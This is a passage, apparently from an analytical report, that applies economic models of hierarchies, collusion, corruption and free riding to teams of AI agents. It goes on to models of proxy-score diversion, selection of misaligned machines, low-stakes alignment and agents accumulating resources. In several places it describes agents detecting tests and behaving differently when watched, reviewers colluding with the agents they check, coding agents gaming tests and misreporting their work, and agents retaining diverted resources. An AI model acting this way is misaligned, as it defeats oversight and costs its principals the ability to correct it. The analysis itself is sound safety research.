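The firm in the worked estimate gives each task to one agent, so its yearly loss is the sum of the losses on separate tasks. But agents also work in groups. In the systems Rauba and colleagues describe, a supervising agent splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. A shortfall can then pass from one agent to the next, and an agent that should catch it may have the same weakness as the agent that caused it. Economists have studied similar problems in firms and government offices.

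### Intent lost at each layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, offered an explanation of why firms don't grow forever. A manager can supervise only a limited number of people, so a larger firm needs more layers of managers. Each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended, a fraction Williamson called "control". If this fraction is a at every step, aᵐ of the original intent survives m steps, and the rest is the cumulative control loss.

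| Loss per step | Intent left after 5 steps | Intent left after 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 49% |
| 10% | 59% | 2.5% |

Some of this loss comes from honest mistakes. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a message or picture along a chain. In one, 18 people redrew an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson argued that instructions and reports degrade in the same way even when everyone in a firm wants the same thing, and degrade further when they don't. Only the additional loss is an agency cost, because a faithful agent of equal ability would also garble some messages.

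Adding a layer can still be profitable because it multiplies the number of workers. In Williamson's model, only the bottom layer produces anything. If each supervisor has s subordinates, another layer multiplies output by a × s. Suppose each AI agent supervises five others, control (a) is 80%, perfectly faithful work by a bottom-level agent is worth $3, and every agent costs $1 to run.

| Layers | Bottom-level agents | All agents | Intent that reaches the bottom | Value of output | Profit |
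|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | $3 | $2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 80% | $12 | $6 |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 64% | $48 | $17 |
| 4 | 125 | 156 | 51% | $192 | $36 |
| 5 | 625 | 781 | 41% | $768 | −$13 |

Output quadruples with every layer, but profit peaks at four layers. If each layer lost only 2%, profit would keep rising for more than 40 layers, far more than any organisation could fill. Ten layers would include almost two million bottom-level agents, and 83% of the original intent would reach them.

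A small loss per step therefore does little harm in a branching hierarchy but much more in a long chain, where each agent takes over the previous agent's work. A project that goes through 35 such handovers loses half its intent without gaining any workers.

### Supervising the supervisors

Williamson took the loss at each layer as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) asked in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* whether shirking would cause it. Mookherjee (2009) describes their model in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. Each employee decides how much of the week to work without knowing whether a supervisor will check. The employer pays for the full week unless the supervisor checks, in which case it pays only for the time worked.

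An owner who does all the checking herself can't expand for long, because each new worker makes her less likely to check any of the others. She can instead hire enough supervisors to keep the chance of being checked the same for everyone, including the supervisors. Each person then works as hard as in the small firm. Slack among supervisors doesn't compound from layer to layer, because a worker's effort depends only on pay and the chance of being checked. As long as hiring workers was more profitable than doing the work herself, the owner can add layers and raise profit without limit.

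This works only if the checks are unpredictable. Employees who know when someone is watching will work only at those times. Getting 100 people to work half the week would take 100 supervisors who each watch for half the week. Those supervisors would need the same amount of watching, and the owner would eventually have to do 50 weeks of watching every week. A surprise check takes less supervision because it also affects the hours when nobody is watching.

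AI agents may be able to recognise when they are being checked. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that models try to work out whether they are in a test or in real use, and adjust their behaviour to the oversight they expect. An audit that looks different from ordinary work is then no more effective than an announced inspection. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, employees also lose money when a check catches them, and AI agents would need some substitute for that penalty.

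Economists disagree about whether the result is correct. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, write that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee presents it as sound and describes later models that reach it under more realistic assumptions. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, derived a limit on firm size from a different source, the rents that agents extract from private information. These rents make the firm less efficient, by an amount that depends on the length of its hierarchy.

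The economist Yingyi Qian's model restored the limit by assuming that a supervisor's effort affects output directly as well as through monitoring. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why it should. For AI supervisors, a plausible reason is that an agent that splits up a job, rewrites the instructions and merges the results can put its own mistakes into the product. Williamson's multiplication fits such agents better than Calvo and Wellisz's model, which suits agents that only check others' work.

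### When correction stops the multiplication

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject a claim by the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller that effective monitoring lets organisations grow without losing efficiency. They argue that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. This is a good objection if the checker has only the previous copy to compare with, but a checker who has the first drawing of the owl can use it to correct the eighteenth.

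Suppose each step loses 2% of the remaining intent. A check on the latest step can repair only new errors, while a check against the original brief can also repair earlier ones.

| Check at each step | After 5 steps | After 35 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 49% | 13% |
| Repairs 60% of new errors | 96% | 75% | 45% |
| Repairs 10% of all errors, old and new | 93% | 85% | 85% |
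| Repairs 60% of all errors, old and new | 99% | 99% | 99% |

If each step loses a share e of the surviving intent, and a check against the original aim then restores a share r of everything missing, the surviving intent levels off at r/(r + e − re) instead of shrinking toward zero as the chain grows. Over a long enough chain, even a weak check of this kind preserves more than a strong check that corrects only the latest step's loss. This holds only if the damage can be repaired, which rules out cases such as a deleted file with no backup.

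AI agents have an advantage over Bartlett's volunteers because software can pass the original brief to every agent word for word. Reports sent back up are more of a problem. A human supervisor lacks the time to read everything. Rauba and colleagues point out that an AI supervisor can run for longer, but the combined material from its sub-agents may not fit into its context window, and models tend to lose information in long texts. It may have to rely on summaries, each of which loses more information. A supervisor could check the underlying files for a random sample of tasks to at least estimate how much the summaries leave out.

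A simulation by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn suggests how a supervisor could lose control of even an honest and obedient worker. A slightly misinformed supervisor asks slightly wrong questions, so the answers leave her worse informed. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. However, their earlier version produced no collapse. Control collapsed only after they assumed that answers get disproportionately worse as the questions do, so the simulation is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

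### Free riding in teams

When two people lift a crate together, nobody can tell from the result how hard each one lifted, so each can let the other do more of the work. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this is why firms have a monitor, who watches the team and keeps whatever is left after paying its members. Keeping the remainder gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully.

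A team can hire its own monitor. *cheung on alchian and demsetz* (2015), a blog post, repeats a story told by the economist Steven Cheung about men who hauled boats up the Yangtze under an overseer's whip. An American passenger demanded an end to the brutality. The captain told her that the men owned the right to haul boats there and had hired the overseer themselves.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave the principal a different role, which is to pay the team in a way it could not arrange for itself. Suppose each of five agents can put in effort a, which adds a to the team's output and costs the agent ½a². Surplus is highest when each agent's effort is 1. If the agents divide the output equally, each keeps a fifth of what its own effort adds, so it chooses an effort of 0.2. The team then achieves 36% of the possible surplus. A team of two would achieve 75%, and a team of ten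 19%.

The best effort is worthwhile for each agent only if their pay rises by $1 whenever the team's output rises by $1. Five agents would then together receive $5 for every extra $1 the team produces, so someone outside the team has to make up the difference. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* call this outsider a "budget breaker". The agents can fund the difference by paying fixed fees in advance. In the example, each pays $4 and receives $5, which leaves $0.50 after the cost of effort.

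The arrangement also gives the outsider a reason to bribe an agent to do nothing. If one agent idles, the outsider pays out $5 less and receives output worth $1 less, leaving a $4 gain from which it could pay the bribe.

A developer training a team of AI agents can play the outsider and give each agent the whole team reward, since training rewards aren't money. In Malenfant's game, the selfish agent's share of the team reward was too small to make it look up the hazard. With the whole reward, it would have earned 0.90 by looking, compared with 0.35 for answering its own question. But if the team's score is a poor proxy for what the developer wants, giving each agent the whole reward also gives it a stronger reason to exploit the score. In a large team, the score also provides little information about any one agent, because most of the score's variation comes from the others.

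### Collusion between supervisor and agent

An agent and its supervisor may both gain by deceiving the principal. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, warned that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation. In his 1986 model, a worker knows whether a job is easy or hard, and can get away with less effort by pretending that an easy job is hard. To prevent this, the employer has to pay the worker a rent, in the form of a bonus for full effort on easy jobs.

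A supervisor sometimes finds proof that a job is easy, which means the employer doesn't need to pay the worker a bonus. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't forge it. If the bonus is $100, the worker would pay up to $100 for the supervisor's silence, and a supervisor on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse.

The employer can outbid the worker by offering the supervisor $100 for each proof. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the employer can reduce the supervisor's salary by the average reward and lose nothing. A cautious supervisor wants compensation for the uncertain income, so the employer does better to reduce the worker's bonus too. A smaller bonus leaves the worker less to share with the supervisor, but it also weakens the worker's incentive. Hiring the supervisor is still worthwhile if the supervisor's salary is low enough.

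Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The supervisor's reports are then all true, so an employer who only verifies reports would miss the collusion.

An AI agent usually has no money for a bribe, but the same logic applies wherever the reviewer gains from approving the work. If developers reward a team of agents for finishing jobs and the reviewer shares that reward, the reviewer gains nothing by sending work back. Tirole's remedy would be to reward the reviewer for finding faults that someone else can confirm. Confirmation matters because an AI reviewer, unlike Tirole's supervisor, can invent faults.

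The arrangement of the checkers also affects the risk. Mookherjee describes a model by Saikat Datta in which auditors detect collusion by comparing reports from successive layers, and contradictions become rarer as the firm adds layers. In a model by Masatoshi Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping responsibilities and the firm compares their reports side by side. Collusion doesn't limit that firm's size. These results favour having several reviewers examine the same work separately over having each reviewer approve the previous one's verdict.

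### Corruption that gets easier as it spreads

Collusion becomes harder to control when honest supervisors are scarce. Andvig and Moene (1990), in *How corruption may corrupt*, assumed that officials expect less punishment as more of their colleagues become corrupt. One reason, according to *The Economics of Corruption in Less Developed Countries* (Bardhan, 1996), is that an official loses less when caught by a corrupt superior than by an honest one. Andvig and Moene's model has two stable outcomes, one with little corruption and one with a lot, and otherwise similar countries can end up in either.

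As a simplified example, suppose a bribe is worth $100, the penalty is $500, and a superior notices 40% of bribes. Honest superiors report what they notice and corrupt ones don't. If the share of corrupt officials is x, the expected penalty is $200 × (1 − x), so taking the bribe pays when x is above 50%. Below that level corruption dies out, and above it everyone eventually becomes corrupt. A temporary shock that pushes the share from 45% to 55% therefore has a permanent effect.

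The same arithmetic explains why Mauro (2004), in *The Persistence of Corruption and Slow Economic Growth*, concluded that ambitious reforms are more likely to work than gradual ones. If 60% of officials are corrupt, raising the penalty to $600 makes the expected penalty $96, and bribery still pays. Raising it to $1,000 makes the expected penalty $160, so corruption starts to fall. Once the share of corrupt officials drops below 50%, the old penalty is enough to keep it falling. If everyone is corrupt, no penalty works because nobody reports anything. Mauro thinks countries in that position may need pressure from outside bodies.

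AI agents that check one another could face the same problem, since each agent that learns to overlook shortcuts leaves one fewer reliable checker. If most agents in a firm are copies of one model, an update that makes the model more lenient could move the whole firm past the tipping point overnight. A corrected update could move it back just as quickly, which no civil service can do, but someone outside the group has to notice the problem first. A firm should therefore keep some checks that don't depend on the agents, such as human audits or fixed tests.

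### Checkers with the same blind spots

Checkers can also fail together without collusion. Suppose a firm has three AI agents check each piece of work, and each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the agents are identical and miss the same faults, 20% get past, and the extra two checkers are useless. The last column below shows a more realistic intermediate case, in which half of each checker's misses are faults that no checker of this kind can see, and the rest are independent.

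| Number of checkers | Faults missed if independent | If identical | If half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% | 10.0% |

In the earlier task, three independent checkers would reduce the expected loss from $3,000 to $24, while three identical ones would reduce it to $600. If the checkers shared half their misses, about $300 would remain, and adding more checkers would not bring it below $300.

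Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

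Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer from another company therefore helps less than it seems, and the benefit may shrink as models improve.

These percentages can't replace the 50% in the table, because they apply only when both models are wrong and don't show how often that happens. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than if they guessed at random. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and choosing among fixed answers is very different from reviewing a large piece of code.

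Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model judges others by comparing their answers with its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. A firm that uses such a judge's verdicts to set its auditing budget will underestimate how often weaker agents fall short. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

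Rewarding a checker for each fault it finds can discourage collusion, but it doesn't help the checker find faults it can't recognise. Catching those takes a different kind of check, such as running the program on new data or asking a customer whether it does the job. Reviewers should also see the original brief and the work itself. If they all rely on the agent's own report, one misleading sentence can deceive them all, as sometimes happened with Greenblatt's lenient AI reviewers.

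## A market model in which diversion stays low or spreads

AI agents can also affect one another without working on the same team. Firms hire from the same pool of workers and rely on the same networks and software, so misconduct by one firm's agents can change what another firm's agents do. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, built a model of these links in which identical agents can settle at either a low or a very high level of diversion.

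### How an agent divides its capacity

Each of many identical firms owns some AI capacity, A. The firm's agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that raises a proxy score. A coding agent, for example, might spend b on getting a program past its tests without making the program work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity. The owner then hires workers to complement the useful work. Finally, a "common loss" may destroy part of every firm's output at once.

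The agent chooses b to make this sum as large as possible:

mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

- Π(a) is the firm's profit before any common loss
- m is the share of that profit the firm expects to keep, given the chance of a common loss
- ψ is the weight the agent puts on the proxy score
- b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score

The agent therefore values both expected profit and the proxy score. It diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much expected profit as it adds to the score:

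mΠ′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Π′(a) is the profit from one more unit of useful work. If the left side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent with a misaligned objective can still behave perfectly.

In the basic model nobody audits the agent or punishes it. All the restraint comes from the agent's own interest in profit.

### Two opposing forces

Diversion makes useful work scarcer and so more valuable. In Pinter's main example, each firm has one unit of capacity. If every agent raises its diversion from 0.1 to 0.5, useful work falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Output falls by 11%, but the profit from one more unit of useful work rises by 60%. If wages stayed the same, that profit would rise by 48%. The rest of the increase comes from wages, which fall by 11% because firms want fewer workers, and this makes useful AI work more profitable. Pinter calls the restraining effect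 of these prices "price discipline".

The other force comes from the common loss, whose probability is q = 1 − exp(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to it. If people keep a fraction ρ of their income when the loss happens, then m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q. More diversion lowers m and makes useful work less rewarding, but it doesn't lower the proxy score. In the example, ξ is 5 and ρ is 0.01, so a common loss destroys 99% of output.

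| Diversion by every agent | Chance of a common loss | Expected profit from one more unit of useful work | Proxy score from one more unit of diversion | What each agent then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.133 | 0.115 | Less diversion |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.032 | 0.038 | More diversion |

Scarcity made useful work 60% more valuable, but the share of profit that firms expected to keep fell from 61% to 9%. Each agent is too small to affect the overall risk, so it treats that risk as fixed and diverts more.

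Pinter describes two ways diversion might cause losses elsewhere. Agents can interfere with outside systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, or a fault at one firm can spread through systems that many firms share. For example, in a study Pinter cites, 759 of 2,232 American hospitals had network disruptions that coincided with a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. The second route is more relevant to mild misalignment, because careless work could cause a shared failure without any agent intending harm.

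The second force also depends on the loss reducing profit but not the proxy score. A coding agent can earn credit for passing a test today even if a later failure wipes out the firm's income. If the loss reduced the score and profit by the same proportion, the loss would no longer affect the agent's choice. Diversion would still endanger other firms, but that danger wouldn't lead to more diversion.

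### Three equilibria with the same agents

An equilibrium is a level of diversion that agents choose when they expect everyone else to choose it too. The example has three.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss, as a share of the maximum | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Output people expect to keep | 86% | 16% | 1.5% |
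| Feedback gain Γ | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.38 |
| Stable? | Yes | No | Yes |

The feedback gain Γ measures how much more agents divert when they expect total diversion to be one unit higher. At the low equilibrium, Γ is about 0.58, so agents that expect an extra 0.01 of diversion divert an extra 0.0058. If they then expect that increase too, they add another 0.0034, and so on. The total effect is 1/(1 − Γ) times the initial change, or about 2.4 times here. When Γ is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and diversion doesn't settle near where it started.

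Pinter's formula explains why Γ is highest in the middle:

Γ = e/[(1 − γ)/a + 1/(b₀ + b)]

Here e is the proportional fall in m per extra unit of diversion, and γ is the percentage rise in output from 1% more useful work. The first term in the brackets represents the scarcity of useful work, and the second the diminishing returns to the proxy score. At the low equilibrium the second term is large (7.7), because a little diversion has already produced most of the easy gains in the proxy score. At the high equilibrium the first term is large (6.3), because hardly any useful work remains. In the middle the two terms add up to only 3.4, too little to offset the effect of rising risk.

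The middle equilibrium is therefore a tipping point. Agents that expect diversion of 0.40 choose about 0.42. If they then expect 0.42, they choose 0.44, and diversion climbs until it reaches 0.87. Agents that expect 0.30 choose 0.28, and diversion falls to 0.03. Andvig and Moene's model of corruption has a tipping point for a similar reason, because each official's choice also depends on what the others do. Pinter cautions that this sequence describes agents revising their expectations, and that the model doesn't specify how a real economy would move between equilibria.

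There can be only one equilibrium if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀)/[4(1 − γ)] < 1

The left side is 1.7 in the example. Lowering ξ from 5 to 2.9 would bring it below 1 and rule out the tipping point. The condition is stricter than necessary, so an economy that fails it may still have a single equilibrium.

The low equilibrium also disappears if ψ, the weight on the proxy score in the agents' objective, rises by about 18%, from 0.023 to above 0.0272. Restoring the old weight would not necessarily bring back low diversion, because the high equilibrium persists until ψ falls below 0.0167. A company whose training had made its agents slightly worse might therefore have to improve them well beyond their original state to return to low diversion.

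These numbers show that a collapse is possible but not that it is likely. Even at the low equilibrium, the economy in the example has a 14% chance of losing almost everything.

### Too much capacity and too little checking

Pinter then lets firms choose how much AI capacity to install. In a milder example, where a common loss destroys half of output, firms install 1.0 unit each, although 0.86 would be best for people overall. Their agents divert about a third of the capacity and would divert 36% of any extra unit.

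At the amount of AI capacity firms choose, one more unit is worth 0.200 to its owner, just enough to cover its cost, but only 0.141 to society. By Pinter's formulas, three-quarters of the difference comes from the added risk of a common loss, most of which falls on others. Another fifth arises because wages rise when all firms expand, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The rest comes from the further diversion that the higher risk causes. A charge on AI capacity could correct the excess.

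The result can reverse when the economy has more than one industry. Suppose software agents divert a lot of capacity and agents that make devices divert almost none. More capacity in devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's two-industry example, a charge on only the industry with little diversion lowers welfare, while a charge on the other raises it. An equal charge on both raises welfare, but only as much as a 0.05% increase in consumption would. The reversal disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

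Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers the weight ψ that the agent puts on the proxy score. Each firm expects to profit from its agents' extra useful work at current wages, but when every firm verifies more, wages rise and the gain shrinks. Without a common risk, firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification. If there is a common risk, verification also protects other firms, so firms could buy either too much or too little.

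Moving money from capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. In Pinter's example, firms start with about 1.2 units of capacity, of which agents divert 0.44. If firms cut ψ by a further 10% and fund this by buying 0.05 fewer units of capacity, useful work stays almost the same and diversion falls by about an eighth. This reduces the risk to everyone else, but a firm has no reason to do it because it neither gains nor loses from a small shift.

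The model also covers a single provider whose agents work for many firms and act together. This provider takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, and that it endangers all their profits, which discourages it. Concentration among providers can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

### Asking language models for the numbers

Nobody has measured ψ or ξ, so Pinter asked four language models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to suggest values. Each gave three assessments of an imaginary British economy with 10,000 identical software firms, whose coding agents each work 1,000 hours a year. The models estimated how much capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

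Besides the central estimates, the models described 36 scenarios, and two of them produced far worse results than the rest.

| | 12 central assessments | First adverse scenario | Second adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion without common risk | 1.0–6.5% | 8% | 24% |
| Chance of a loss at 10% diversion | 0.5–2.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Income destroyed by a loss | 10–20% | 55% | 70% |
| Resulting diversion | 1.0–6.6% | 32% | 62% |
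| Resulting chance of a loss | 0.10–1.33% | 68% | 83% |

The low diversion in the central assessments comes mostly from the inputs. The language models supplied figures of 1.0% to 6.5%, and the economic model added at most 0.13 percentage points. The exercise therefore provides no independent evidence that agents divert little. It shows that the feedback hardly matters if diversion and risk are both as low as these guesses. All 12 assessments have a single equilibrium, even when Pinter varies the assumptions about production and the scale of the proxy score.

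At these values, diversion also reduces output only slightly. In this exercise, a 1% cut in useful AI work lowers output by only 0.1%, so diverting 6.6% of capacity lowers it by about 0.7%. The chance of a common loss lowers output by roughly another 0.2% on average.

In the two adverse scenarios, feedback accounts for most of the diversion, raising it from 8% to 32% in one and from 24% to 62% in the other. Each scenario still has only one equilibrium, so a severe outcome doesn't require a tipping point. Pinter also found a combination of values with three equilibria, at diversion of 0%, 8.5% and 28%. Each value was within the range that one language model gave as plausible, but none of the language models proposed the combination, and nobody knows how likely it is.

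The guesses have other weaknesses. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of the language models that produced them. Diversion also meant manipulating tests inside a firm in some guesses and interfering with shared systems in others, and the two would carry very different risks.

### Does the agent care about profit?

Price discipline works only on an agent that values profit. An agent that valued only the proxy score would divert all its capacity, however much useful work was worth. In one of the central assessments, agents divert 2% of capacity, but by Pinter's equations, halving the weight they put on profit would raise that to about 37%, even with no common risk.

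The agent must also notice when useful work becomes more valuable. Pinter assumes the agent knows the firm's revenue and labour costs, but a coding agent usually sees neither. In Su's experiment on office tasks, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Coding agents do a lot of useful work, but training and instructions explain that at least as well as an interest in the firm's profits does.

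Prices could still lead owners to restrain diversion, since each shortfall loses them more money when useful work is scarcer, which makes audits more worthwhile. But real owners know less than the owners in Pinter's model. An owner who underestimates ψ will expect more useful work than the agent delivers and install too much capacity. If profits are then lower than expected, the owner may blame weak demand or an incapable agent. Pinter leaves this kind of hidden information for later research.

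### When selection changes what agents want

Pinter holds the agents' objective fixed. That is reasonable over a year or two with a given model, but over longer periods some kinds of agent will spread and others will disappear. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which machines copy their own software onto the new machines they build. People decide how much electricity each machine gets but can't change its software.

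An efficient machine builds one replacement and spends the rest of its effort on goods for people. A slightly misaligned one might build 1.01 replacements. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both get the same amount of electricity. The misaligned machines then double in number every 70 generations, while the number of efficient ones stays constant.

With perfect transparency, the price of misaligned machines falls. Firms that own them then gain little by running them and buy less electricity, so the machines stop spreading. Ely and Szentes proved that any imperfection in what buyers can see removes this protection, because as a deviation gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks faster than the machine's advantage. Suppose a machine that builds a share δ of extra copies gains δ in growth and loses 10δ² because some buyers notice. At δ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.4, twice the advantage, and the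 machine dies out. At δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.001, a tenth of the advantage, and the machine spreads. Better monitoring would raise the coefficient above 10, but machines with small enough deviations would still spread.

In the model, the only stable outcome is one where machines build only machines and people consume nothing. This challenges the idea that mildness makes misalignment harmless, since small deviations are the ones that prices fail to stop. But the theorem gives no timescale, and it assumes that people cannot correct the software. AI companies can retrain or withdraw a model, although they too may overlook small deviations.

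In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removed human control and asked whether agents could keep one another aligned. In the model, AI farmers grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and choose how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. Each follows a short written constitution, which it revises between rounds. Generous farmers invest less and so acquire fewer farms. In simulations with language models, simple generosity disappeared quickly.

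Constitutions that also refused trade with selfish farmers lasted longer. The strictest traded only with farmers that applied the same rule, but they too eventually collapsed, and more steeply. To see why in a simplified case, suppose strict farmers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, while selfish ones keep everything and trade with anyone willing. If strict farmers make up a share p of the population, they find a partner with probability p and invest half the result, so they grow in proportion to 0.5p. Selfish farmers grow in proportion to 1 − p. The strict farmers' share therefore rises only while p is above two-thirds, and below that it soon falls to zero.

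Chassang had more success with "pragmatic" farmers, which share and refuse trade only when they form a large enough majority. When outnumbered, they behave like selfish farmers, so they survive and can resume sharing later, although people would get nothing from them until then. They kept alignment higher and for longer than the alternatives. The farmers must also be able to read one another's constitutions, whereas principals in most real cases of delegation can't see what an agent wants so directly.

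*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tested how language-model agents change when a market determines which ones survive. The share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94% when the market rewarded accuracy, but fell from 37% to 10% when it rewarded using less text. The experiment had only 10 runs per market, but both changes were statistically significant, and a market that rewarded neither produced no significant change. Markets may therefore improve agents when buyers can recognise good work, and make them worse when buyers see only the price.

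*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives conditions under which selection favours alignment even though alignment slows an AI system's reproduction. People have to reward aligned systems in normal times, or favour them when rebuilding after a disaster. If the rewards fully offset the slower reproduction, selection favours complete alignment. If people can't direct their help toward aligned systems, selection favours no alignment, so this protection also depends on people being able to tell which systems are aligned.

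## When agency costs stay bounded and when they lead to loss of control

Small losses stay small if people can correct the responsible agents soon enough. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people don't care much about any small number of an AI system's decisions, only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, the system may do badly for a while when it meets something new, but retraining removes the mistakes before they do much harm.

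### A limit on the total loss

Suppose one decision can cost at most D, the system makes k decisions before retraining on a mistake takes effect, and it makes T decisions in all. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of

D × k × √T

He measures the loss against an aligned system of similar ability, the same baseline that agency cost requires. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The table uses a constant of 1, a D of $10 and a k of 100.

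| Decisions (T) | Limit on total loss | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $0.10 |

In the top row, the limit is no better than the worst case, in which every decision costs $10. The limit becomes useful only after more than k² decisions.

Heavier use of agents also weakens the limit, because k counts decisions, not days. If a firm quadruples its use of agents but retrains no more often, k quadruples. The limit on total loss over a year then rises eightfold, and the limit on average loss per decision doubles.

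Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for the standard training method, but only on "convex" problems, where small improvements always lead toward the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because a training method too weak to find good behaviour would also handicap the aligned system used for comparison.

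The coding logs cover a period when developers repeatedly retrained their models, and agents still often misreported their work. One reader's later comment that existing techniques were good enough to declare victory on low-stakes alignment therefore seems premature.

### How the conditions can fail

The stakes of a single decision may be higher than they look. An agent can delete work that has no backup, and copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. If 100,000 copies each cause a $10 loss by skipping a check, the total loss is $1 million before anyone can retrain them. The loss could be far larger if the mistakes combine to bring down a system that many firms share.

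Correction may also come late, because developers can't train on a mistake until someone finds it. A flaw in a research result may take years to surface, and the agent keeps making the same mistake in the meantime.

Retraining an agent quickly helps only if someone recognises its bad decisions. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, which gives the exact value of every decision, and he concedes that nobody can compute one. If graders can't see that an agent skipped a check, training won't discourage it. A 2% shortfall then stays at 2% of the work's value however long the agent runs. The total loss in dollars has no limit and grows in proportion to T instead of √T, like the steady loss in the worked estimate.

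Finally, the agents must be unable to corrupt their own training or take resources from people faster than people can respond. Safeguards that slow down every large change would help, but Christiano thinks they might not be enough, because the situation could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

Steady agency costs therefore lead to loss of control only if they weaken people's ability to correct the agents. They could do so by leaving the agents in control of resources, by degrading the research that correction depends on, or by changing the agents' goals.

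### Resources that agents keep

When agents divert resources, they usually waste them without gaining anything lasting. An agent that diverts computing capacity to passing a test keeps none of it when the task ends. The danger of losing control grows if agents can keep the resources they divert and use them to get more.

A simple equation illustrates the difference. Its rates are invented, so it is not a forecast. Let x be the share of resources that agents control for their own purposes:

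dx/dt = λ(1 − x) + γx(1 − x) − ρx

- λ is leakage, the rate at which everyday misconduct moves resources from people to agents
- γ is self-reinforcing growth, the rate at which agents use what they hold to gain more
- ρ is recapture, the rate at which people find these resources and take them back

Suppose agents start with nothing, λ is 0.005 a year and γ is 0.3 a year.

| Recapture rate (ρ) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
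|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 14% | 47% | 67% |

After five years the two cases still look fairly similar, and an observer with rough data might not be able to tell them apart.

Agency costs stay bounded if recapture (ρ) is faster than growth (γ). The agents' share then settles near λ/(ρ − γ), where λ is leakage, and halving the leakage roughly halves the share, from 2.4% to 1.2%. If growth is faster, the share settles near 1 − ρ/γ, which doesn't depend on leakage. With half the leakage, the agents' share reaches 10% after about 11.5 years instead of 8.5, but it still ends up at 67%, so better everyday conduct can't replace the ability to take resources back.

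The equation assumes that recapture stays equally easy, but agents with more resources might be better at resisting it. Suppose ρ starts at 0.5 and falls in proportion to (1 − x)². If the share starts low, it still settles at about 2.7%, but if a shock pushes it above 37%, it rises to 100%. Pinter's model has a similar tipping point.

Leakage in this sense is probably close to zero for most current agents. It would rise if developers gave agents lasting memory, their own accounts, or computing capacity that carried over between tasks.

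### Careless safety work

People can take resources back only if they know what their agents are doing, and AI agents now do some of the research meant to help people find this out. Redwood Research thinks careless research of this kind is the main near-term risk from fitness-seeking AIs, whose goal is mostly to do well in training and tests.

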